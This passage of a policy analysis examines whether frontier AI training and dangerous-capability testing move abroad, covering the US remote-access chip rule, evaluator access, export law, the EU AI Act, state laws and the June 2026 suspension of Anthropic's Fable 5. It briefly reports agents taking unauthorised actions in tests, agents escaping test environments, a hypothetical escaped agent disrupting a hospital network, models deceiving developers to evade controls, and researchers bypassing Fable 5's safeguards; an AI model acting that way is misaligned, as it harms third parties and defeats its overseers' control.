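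A developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centres, but the Bureau adds together the capacity of "linked" centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The law firm already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Separation would help a developer with many small jobs but would do little for a large pre-training run, whose chips must exchange data constantly.

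### What suppliers have to find out

Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking who will use the chips, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. Suppliers have to ask whether the data centre's customers include restricted companies, and the Bureau expects them to keep records of the centre's own checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows, unless the supplier resolves the doubt. Even when no licence is needed, the supplier has to warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

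According to Jones Day, the Bureau also requires a licence when someone uses the computers to train models for restricted companies. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rules by paying a Malaysian contractor to train a model and hand it over.

The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. The Bureau claims this power over foreign operators because of where the chips' technology comes from. The National Law Review (2026) explains that a foreign-made chip subject to American export law remains subject to it after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server.

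Operators already providing such services had 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau's guidance of 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the American government's new term for AI). Operators that continue without a licence face future export restrictions, which could prevent a data centre from getting new chips.

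An exclusion covers commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or videos for social media users. ByteDance may benefit, since recommendations are central to its video apps, but only for computers it uses solely for recommendations. According to the National Law Review, anyone relying on the exclusion must file with the Bureau.

### Five countries and an American exemption

The Bureau added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It applies whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries too high. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates as well, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

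Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. An American developer can therefore still fill a Malaysian data centre with its own chips, whatever its reasons for locating there. The rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to use data centres in south-east Asia, but it does little to prevent the gradual American expansion abroad described in the previous section.

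The Bureau also put pressure on host governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and those countries could face measures including import restrictions and tighter licensing of chips. Malaysia had already started to respond to American concerns. Earlier in November, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. A host that profits from light rules has to weigh the rental income against the risk to its own supply of chips.

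### Doubts about the Bureau's authority

The Bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the Bureau also now maintains that supplying Chinese companies with computing power in this way has been illegal since 2023. If the Bureau is right, operators like the one in Singapore were breaking the law while believing they complied with it. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable.

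WilmerHale also raises doubt about the rule's future, because the Bureau may lack the legal authority to regulate remote access. The Bureau had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to do so, but it then issued the rule without one. The doubt is serious, and an operator with enough money at stake may challenge the rule in court. Even if it won, it would still have to buy chips from suppliers that depend on the Bureau for their export licences.

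The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The United States has therefore become stricter about who rents chips abroad but has given up its dedicated control on exporting model weights. It can still intervene, as it showed in June 2026 by blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. The loss of the weights control matters mainly for tests of existing models.

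### Early effects on Z.AI and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported how people familiar with two Chinese developers, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and Moonshot, expected it to affect the companies. Two of these people, speaking on condition of anonymity, said that Z.AI had missed its schedule. Neither company had responded. Most of the account was a forecast, since existing providers still had almost three months to obtain licences.

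Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said the new restrictions could delay the end of training and the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computers it trains on and gives priority to overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations said the company expected the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing, because capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so the next flagship, K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

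Some of the delay is instead due to American developers getting better at stopping rivals from using their models' answers for distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. A source told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late. Another source said they had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

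GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when the rule was a week old, so the rule can't explain much of that delay. The source attributed only the possible slip into 2027 to the rule. Moonshot's longer interval between releases is a forecast that depends on a complete loss of access to overseas computing, which had not yet happened.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, drew a distinction similar to Lin's. He expected anti-distillation measures to take effect sooner, because they affect the post-training of intermediate models, and limits on computing to hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship releases. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since Reuters' source blamed anti-distillation measures for delaying a flagship model. Anyone who attributes the whole delay to export controls will overestimate what controls on rented computing can do.

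### How far control of the chips reaches

Chinese developers could move training quickly because they rented and didn't need to build anything. Offshore training grew within months of the H20 restriction in April 2025, and when south-east Asia became difficult, the companies could look elsewhere just as quickly. Reuters reports that Moonshot stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot had also dropped a $150m deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre.

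European countries are not among the five that need extra licences, but the restriction on serving Chinese companies applies worldwide. A data centre in Europe that rents Moonshot more than the equivalent of 750 H100s needs the same licence as one in Malaysia. Moonshot would have to find an operator that obtains a licence, keep its rental below the threshold, or rely on the rule not being enforced.

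All these data centres also buy from the same few companies. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reports that within days of the rule Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four south-east Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that earlier in November Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Such a supplier can change what happens in a Malaysian data centre before any inspector visits it. Because the American government has power over the supplier, it can influence training that takes place outside both the United States and China.

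That power will shrink if China can make good enough chips of its own. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, and Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin that 2027 would be a critical test of whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the change could eventually leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

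Few other governments could copy the American rule, because few have comparable power over the suppliers of advanced chips. A government with that power would also need different information if it wanted to stop unsafe training. The Bureau mostly has to establish who the customer is, which ownership records can show. A safety regulator would have to know what the customer was training and with what safeguards, and the operator of a data centre that rents out its machines may not know that.

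## Where dangerous-capability tests are done, and what makes them move

Controlling the chip supply gives a government much less power over tests of existing models than over training runs. Where a test happens depends mostly on who has the expertise, who may lawfully read the results, and whom the developer and its government trust with the model.

### What an evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outside evaluator's needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. "Black-box" access lets the evaluator send questions and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. "White-box" access lets the evaluator see everything and retrain the model.

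The developer can provide much of this through an interface while keeping the weights on its own machines. An evaluator in London can test a model running in Virginia, and only the questions and results cross the Atlantic. Evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo, another outside evaluator, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

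Moving such a test costs very little. In the inequality for when relocation is worthwhile, M would consist mainly of some staff time and the risk of a leak. That risk can be serious, because a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal trade secrets about its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risk with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Still, a developer has good reason to use a few evaluators it knows well, even if an unfamiliar one in a permissive country would charge less.

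Tests of hacking ability also need a network to attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute tested the model on simulated attacks with many steps in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and was the first model to finish it. A simulated network is software, so an evaluator can set one up almost anywhere, though several tests in 2026 reached real systems belonging to outsiders.

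Laboratory tests are harder to move. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together stood in for a complex virology procedure. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

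The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could have had no effect or even lowered success. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so its results provide little evidence about how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice.

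A trial like this occupies an equipped laboratory and its supervisors for weeks, and it usually needs approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee. A sponsor could save time by running it in a country that requires neither approval, but would have to find a suitable laboratory and recruit volunteers there, and regulators would have less reason to trust the result. M is much larger for a physical test than for a test made up of questions, and the savings are probably modest.

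### When reading an answer becomes an export

American export law can obstruct a test even when everyone involved stays in the United States. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how this happens in biological evaluations, where many of the best experts are foreign.

Suppose an American company wants to know whether its new model could help someone develop a biological weapon. An American evaluator questions the model, and one answer contains export-controlled information. Two sets of rules may apply. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including proprietary information on producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, including biological agents designed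 or modified for military purposes.

The company must then work out whether the information is already public, since both sets of rules exempt information that is generally available. Confidential test results usually don't qualify for this exemption. Training the model only on public documents doesn't guarantee it, because the model may combine them into something that no single document contains. Evaluators test for this ability, so the answers that matter most for safety are also among the most likely to need a licence.

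The evaluator now forwards the answer to a Canadian colleague in the same office. Unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States, the law may treat this as an export to Canada, even though the answer never left the company or the building. Releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the country is called a deemed export.

Whether the company needs permission depends on the colleague's nationality and on which rules apply. Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The Commerce Department lets companies share certain biological technologies with nationals of member countries without a licence. The State Department has some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but none covers controlled information about biological agents.

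| Who reads the controlled answer | Commerce Department rules | State Department rules |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident | No licence | No authorisation |
| National of an Australia Group country | Often no licence | Authorisation needed |
| Other foreign national | Licence usually needed | Authorisation needed |

Permission from either department can take a month or more, but developers try to finish their evaluations within weeks. One round of testing may require several permissions from agencies with different criteria, and the company may need more if it shares the results again to improve the model's safeguards.

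Both departments can also grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A company with a stable team could apply well before its next model is ready, so the waiting time is less of an obstacle than it seems. But a State Department authorisation covers specified technical data, and nobody knows before the test what the model will produce.

The company would gain little by holding the test in London. Sending a controlled answer to a British expert there would be an ordinary export instead of a deemed one, and much the same licensing rules would apply. An American evaluator wouldn't escape the rules by travelling either, because the Commerce Department also forbids Americans anywhere in the world to provide unauthorised services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that an honest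 safety test shouldn't count as such a service, but they want the department to say so, because a researcher might otherwise fear prison for eliciting dangerous information from a model.

A more thorough arrangement would put a copy of the model in a foreign data centre and let only foreign evaluators query it. This might avoid the deemed export. It has also become a little easier because the United States dropped its specific control on exporting model weights. But the developer's American staff couldn't take part in the test or perhaps even see its results, and few companies would accept that to avoid a month's wait.

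Bloomfield and colleagues expect companies under pressure to limit the test to Americans, which excludes useful experts, or to test less. They don't list moving abroad as a workaround. If they are right, export law mostly leads companies to replace good tests with worse ones at home. They also see one benefit in export law, which is that it gives developers a reason to find out beforehand what a public model will reveal, because a model that gives controlled information to a foreign user could itself cause a deemed export.

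OpenAI made a similar complaint in a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025. It listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorisations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so that companies wouldn't need a licence each time. OpenAI would benefit from the change, and one company's complaint can't show how often licences delay tests. But OpenAI was asking for permission to test at home, which is some evidence that it would prefer to keep its testing there.

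In December 2025 Bloomfield and colleagues made a more cautious proposal, under which both departments would publish guidance, review applications within guaranteed times, and create narrow exemptions for approved organisations. To qualify, an organisation might have to screen its staff, admit foreigners only from low-risk countries, keep records for the government and accept periodic audits. The June 2026 block on Anthropic's models went in the opposite direction, shutting out even the company's own foreign employees, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts.

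### Testing for secrets and illegal images

Nuclear weapons capabilities are harder to test. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US government treats information about the design of nuclear weapons, called Restricted Data, as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without official help. A company without security clearances can't lawfully collect this information to check a model's answers, and thorough testing could create more of it.

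Anthropic dealt with this by leaving nuclear tests to the US government. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American weapons stockpile. The tests moved from a private company to a government agency in the same country. A foreign evaluator would be a poor substitute, because the people who can judge the answers work for governments that have nuclear weapons.

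Possessing child sexual abuse imagery is a crime in both Britain and the United States, so a developer that tests whether its safeguards stop a model from producing such images may commit the crime if the safeguards fail. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to do this testing. American federal law had no equivalent permission at the time.

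A difference like this could draw tests to Britain. An American developer could ask an authorised British organisation to test its safeguards and report only whether they held, so that none of the images would go to the United States. The test would move to Britain to get permission, and the United States could bring it back by creating its own authorisation.

### Going where the expertise is

Britain has no major AI developer, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out, but American developers have sent many of their models there for testing. The attraction is AISI, which the British government set up in 2023. Bloomberg, cited by Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at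 OpenAI, considers its overall capacity greater than that of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Companies give AISI their models voluntarily, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would not choose it, because it publishes unwelcome findings. In August 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. Before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had the US government, AISI and private organisations spend thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards, according to Quartz. These tests crossed a border because the developer wanted more scrutiny than it could get at home.

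Private contractors also attract work through their expertise. Bloomfield and colleagues mention Deloitte and Nemesys Insights among the firms that test models for biological risks. Irregular, a security company with Israeli founders, specialises in testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links to a report that names Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. These rivals' reliance on one small firm suggests that they needed skills few others had. It also means that one contractor's mistake can affect much of the industry, wherever the contractor's staff work.

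### Why Britain did not test Mythos 5.1 before release

AISI's position became less secure in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before release, while comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

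Anthropic's statements don't fully explain the decision. According to tbreak's summary of the launch announcement, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. So the limit was geographical, and it excluded AISI. Anthropic didn't say in either statement who set the limit or why it applied to an allied government's testers. It had given no public reason when The Next Web reported the story.

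The most likely explanation is Anthropic's arrangement with the US government. After the June export controls, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations only after the government approved, and it was still discussing access for foreign partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this and also promises American officials expanded early access to models that matter for national security. The terms for Mythos 5.1 two months later seem to continue that arrangement.

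Anthropic's treatment of other European testers supports this reading. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it did not have Mythos 5.1 either, which a quarrel between Anthropic and AISI would not explain. AISI had just made the same criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI. That might have made Anthropic want to avoid AISI, but OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Anthropic also kept working with AISI, and in October they published a joint review of an earlier test of Mythos 5 (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

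The Astra test also shows that the United States had no general bar on British testers at the beginning of September. Washington may have restricted Mythos 5.1 in particular, or Anthropic may have chosen to be careful after its experience in June. Outsiders can't easily tell which, partly because the Trump administration had declined to publish its framework for AI security, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) notes.

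Later that month the White House did intervene more broadly, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. According to the reports, the request came after the release of Mythos 5.1, so it can't by itself explain the earlier decision, although both fit the same policy.

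On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access and was already testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear from the announcement whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. He was confident about the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, since Britain depends on another country's technology.

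AISI could presumably still have tested Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer once it was on sale. Charnock and colleagues explain that this is a poor replacement because the safeguards on a public model can hide what it can do, and limits on how many questions a customer may ask can make the results statistically unreliable. A test after release also comes too late to influence the decision to release.

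The American government wanted the tests done at home because it regarded the model as a national security asset, which removed a capable foreign evaluator. Concern about relocation usually assumes instead that strict rules push hazardous work out of a country. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called the American decision "just the start of what is to come" and thought it unserious for Britain to rely on AISI beyond the next two years. The October agreement suggests he was too pessimistic, at least in the short run.

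Other countries have the same worry. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates from national safety institutes met in Seoul after the June restrictions and asked for access to relevant American information before any similar measures.

One proposed remedy is to make testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute with no power to demand models "has no teeth". A British parliamentary committee recommended giving AISI a legal basis and a stronger role, according to Mondaq. Such a law could work well for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic wants to sell in Britain, but would have much less force over Mythos 5.1, which the company did not offer there at launch. If Britain demanded a model and America ordered the developer to withhold it, the developer would almost certainly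 obey the American order.

### No clear case of escape

None of these cases shows an evaluator moving abroad to escape safety oversight. Developers sent models to AISI for its expertise, gave nuclear testing to an agency with the necessary clearances, and kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States, probably for national security reasons. Of the rules discussed here, export law comes closest to one that might drive tests abroad, but the people who have described this obstacle most carefully worry that companies will shrink or skip tests.

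This is weak evidence about what evaluators would do under stricter rules, because so far the rules have given them little reason to leave. The laws that restrict their work protect weapons information, state secrets and children, and lawmakers aimed them at other people. A rule that required a permit to remove a frontier model's safeguards, for example, would give evaluators a much stronger reason to consider testing abroad.

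Such a move would also be easy to miss, because an evaluator needs only a login. Chinese developers that train abroad need hundreds or thousands of chips, which suppliers, data-centre operators and journalists notice. Developers also often require evaluators to sign confidentiality agreements, and everyone involved has a legitimate reason not to discuss a result that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, and a company with offices in several countries can give a sensitive test to its foreign staff without signing a new contract or buying equipment, which would look to an outsider like an ordinary division of work.

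A government that wanted to know where dangerous-capability tests are done would have to require developers to record where the evaluators and the model were during each test, who had access to the model, and which safeguards they had removed. The location of the data centre alone would reveal very little, because the evaluators may be on another continent.

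## Which rules still apply when the work is done abroad

A developer that moves work abroad avoids only the rules that depend on where the work happens. Rules that depend on who does the work, where the company sells the product, or whose chips it uses can still apply, although some take effect only once there is a product.

### Four links between a state and the work

Suppose a Canadian company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, on American chips, and sells it in Germany. Four governments have some claim to regulate that model, each for a different reason.

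Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that international law lets a state regulate conduct in its territory, and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Malaysia, where the work is done, can enforce its jurisdiction most easily during training, because its officials can enter the building, question the staff and cut off the power. That jurisdiction is much less useful after the run, when the company can copy the weights to another country in minutes.

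A state can regulate its own nationals, including corporations, even when they act abroad. Canada, the company's home country, could forbid its companies to train a certain kind of model anywhere in the world, and fine the parent if a Malaysian subsidiary did so. But courts often assume that a law applies only within the country's borders unless the legislature has made clear that it applies abroad. The company could also move its legal seat to another country, though that is a much bigger step than renting foreign computers.

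As the market for the model, Germany can refuse to let the company sell it, or allow the sale only if the company trained it in a certain way. But German officials may not hear of the model until the company wants to sell it, after any training accident has already happened. If the company never offers the model in Germany, Germany's conditions on sale don't apply.

The United States supplies the chips, which remain subject to its export law in Malaysia. The remote-access rule of November 2026 can therefore bind a Malaysian operator, even if the American government has no connection with the Canadian company or its German customers.

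The company that runs a data centre may come from a different country than the one hosting it. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value, and 56% of those reported to have AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024, include planned projects, and use investment as a proxy for computing capacity. The researchers also could not identify an operator for 36% of the value.

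Even so, a developer that moves a training run abroad may well be renting computing power from an American company. The American government could order that company to keep records of its customers or refuse to serve one of them. Such an order would also cover chips that reached the data centre years earlier, which traditional export controls have trouble doing. Malaysia might object, or give the operator a contrary order. As Richardson and colleagues point out, a legal claim gives a government real control only if the government can enforce it or the company cooperates.

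### What the EU AI Act covers before release

The EU's AI Act applies mainly through a developer's link to the EU market. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on that market, wherever the provider is established. A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks, so the term includes frontier models. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, for payment or free of charge. The definition doesn't depend on where the developer trained the model, so a model trained in Malaysia is still covered if it is sold in Germany.

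The Act also applies to foreign providers of AI systems if people use the systems' output in the EU. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) describes this as a potentially open-ended risk for companies outside the EU, because a provider may be unable to control where output goes after it leaves the platform. In some circumstances a foreign provider must also appoint a representative whom the authorities can reach in the EU, and whose duties go beyond receiving letters.

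The Act requires much less before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, but the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. These exceptions have limits, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers inside and outside the EU that they may have to meet the same requirements as Meta or Google.

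The AI Act's exclusion for early research is the same whether the work is done inside or outside the EU. A developer that wants to do a hazardous training run without interference from the Act therefore gains little by leaving the EU. In both cases, most of its duties under the Act depend on what it does with the model after training.

Some of those duties apply during development. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, extends this to the model's entire life, including the time before release. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, that life starts with the large pre-training run. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations and,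 under the guidelines, should estimate the total before the run starts.

A company that intends to sell in the EU therefore has to begin its safety work while the model is still being trained abroad. But if the company intends to keep the model to itself, the Commission has few obligations to enforce during training and may never find out about the training run.

### Models that stay inside the company

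The AI Act doesn't state whether it covers internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question and sets out the textual arguments on both sides. His best argument for coverage starts with the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin has arguably put the agent into service in the EU.

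A second argument relies on the Act's rule about output. A developer could run an automated research system in the United States and send the results to its European staff. If the staff use those results in the EU, the Act may apply even though nobody in Europe has used the system itself.

One objection is that these provisions cover AI systems, not models. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Pistillo replies that companies rarely use a bare model for internal work and instead build it into a system with tools and permissions. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, supports treating the model as placed on the market once that system is in service. The Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for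 internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

The same recital limits that argument by exempting from the duties for models any purely internal process that isn't essential for providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Pistillo's case is therefore fairly strong for an agent that European engineers use to build a commercial product. It is weaker for a model that a company uses only to research its successor, because that use resembles the work the Act exempts. Many safety researchers worry most about this second use.

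All of these arguments also depend on someone or something being in the EU. A developer that keeps an unreleased model and its outputs away from its European staff can probably avoid the Act altogether. This is inconvenient for a company with a large Dublin office, but much cheaper than moving a data centre.

Huijts, a lawyer who wrote in September 2026 after AI agents had escaped from controlled test environments, argues that the Act may not cover such incidents. The Act generally excludes internal research models and testing before release, so its duties to reduce risks and report incidents may not apply to an accident during a test. Huijts and Pistillo mostly agree on testing, since Pistillo also places research and testing before internal use outside the Act.

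If an agent escaped from a simulated test in Texas and disrupted a hospital network in Spain, Spain would have a strong claim to act because the harm happened there, and its criminal and civil law might offer remedies. The AI Act might still not have required the developer to assess the test beforehand or to report the escape. The exception for real-world testing might not apply, because the developer had planned only a simulation. Huijts also finds that the Digital Services Act, which requires designated platforms and search engines to deal with systemic risks, does little about a model that is not part of the regulated service.

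### State laws and work outside the state

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. It applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500m. Neither definition mentions where the computers or the head office are. The word "initiated" also makes it harder to escape the law by paying a foreign contractor to do the training.

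A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and as Pistillo notes, the plan must cover internal use of its frontier models. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. As written, this applies to a model that the company uses only in Singapore. But the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so it can apply to work abroad without making that work much safer.

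Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. An agent that escaped from a test and stole data without hurting anyone might not meet either condition, whether the test was run at home or abroad.

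California's power to enforce SB 53 outside the state is less certain. Its courts presume that state laws don't govern conduct wholly outside California unless the legislature clearly intended them to. The US Constitution gives a state more freedom to regulate products sold there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. By analogy, California could probably set conditions for selling a model trained elsewhere. A rule about a model that nobody sells or uses in California would have weaker legal support.

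In practice, California can enforce SB 53 against Anthropic and OpenAI, which have their headquarters in San Francisco, even if they move a training run to Texas or Malaysia. The state could do little to enforce it against a foreign developer with no staff, assets or customers there.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is explicitly limited to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to plan for the risks of internal use. The Act would not cover a model trained and used only in Malaysia, even if its developer sold other models in New York. If the developer let a team in Manhattan use the unreleased model, the Act would probably apply to it.

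Illinois's frontier model measure, SB 315, raises the same question about work on remote computers. The biometric privacy suit against Google may indicate how Illinois judges would answer it, but that case involved photographs from Illinois residents, which gave the court a connection to the state. Training a model on data from all over the world has no such obvious connection, so the case would be a better guide to a dispute over Illinois users than to one over a training run.

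Congress may override some of these state rules. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would replace some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Democrats have resisted similar proposals. A federal law would at least remove any advantage developers could gain by moving between states.

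### Export law and the directive of June 2026

As Redwood Research argued, export controls on chips are one of the main barriers to a frontier company leaving the United States. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also restrict a finished model within hours.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared one underlying model, but only trusted partners got Mythos 5, which was less restricted. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government cited national security authorities and ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

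Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, though the order did not require it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would halt practically all new releases.

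Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its own case. Still, if older models could do the same thing, suspending these two would have prevented little harm. Anthropic then trained a new safety filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests.

On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what had resolved the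 department's concern about foreigners' access. Axios called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment", in which OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

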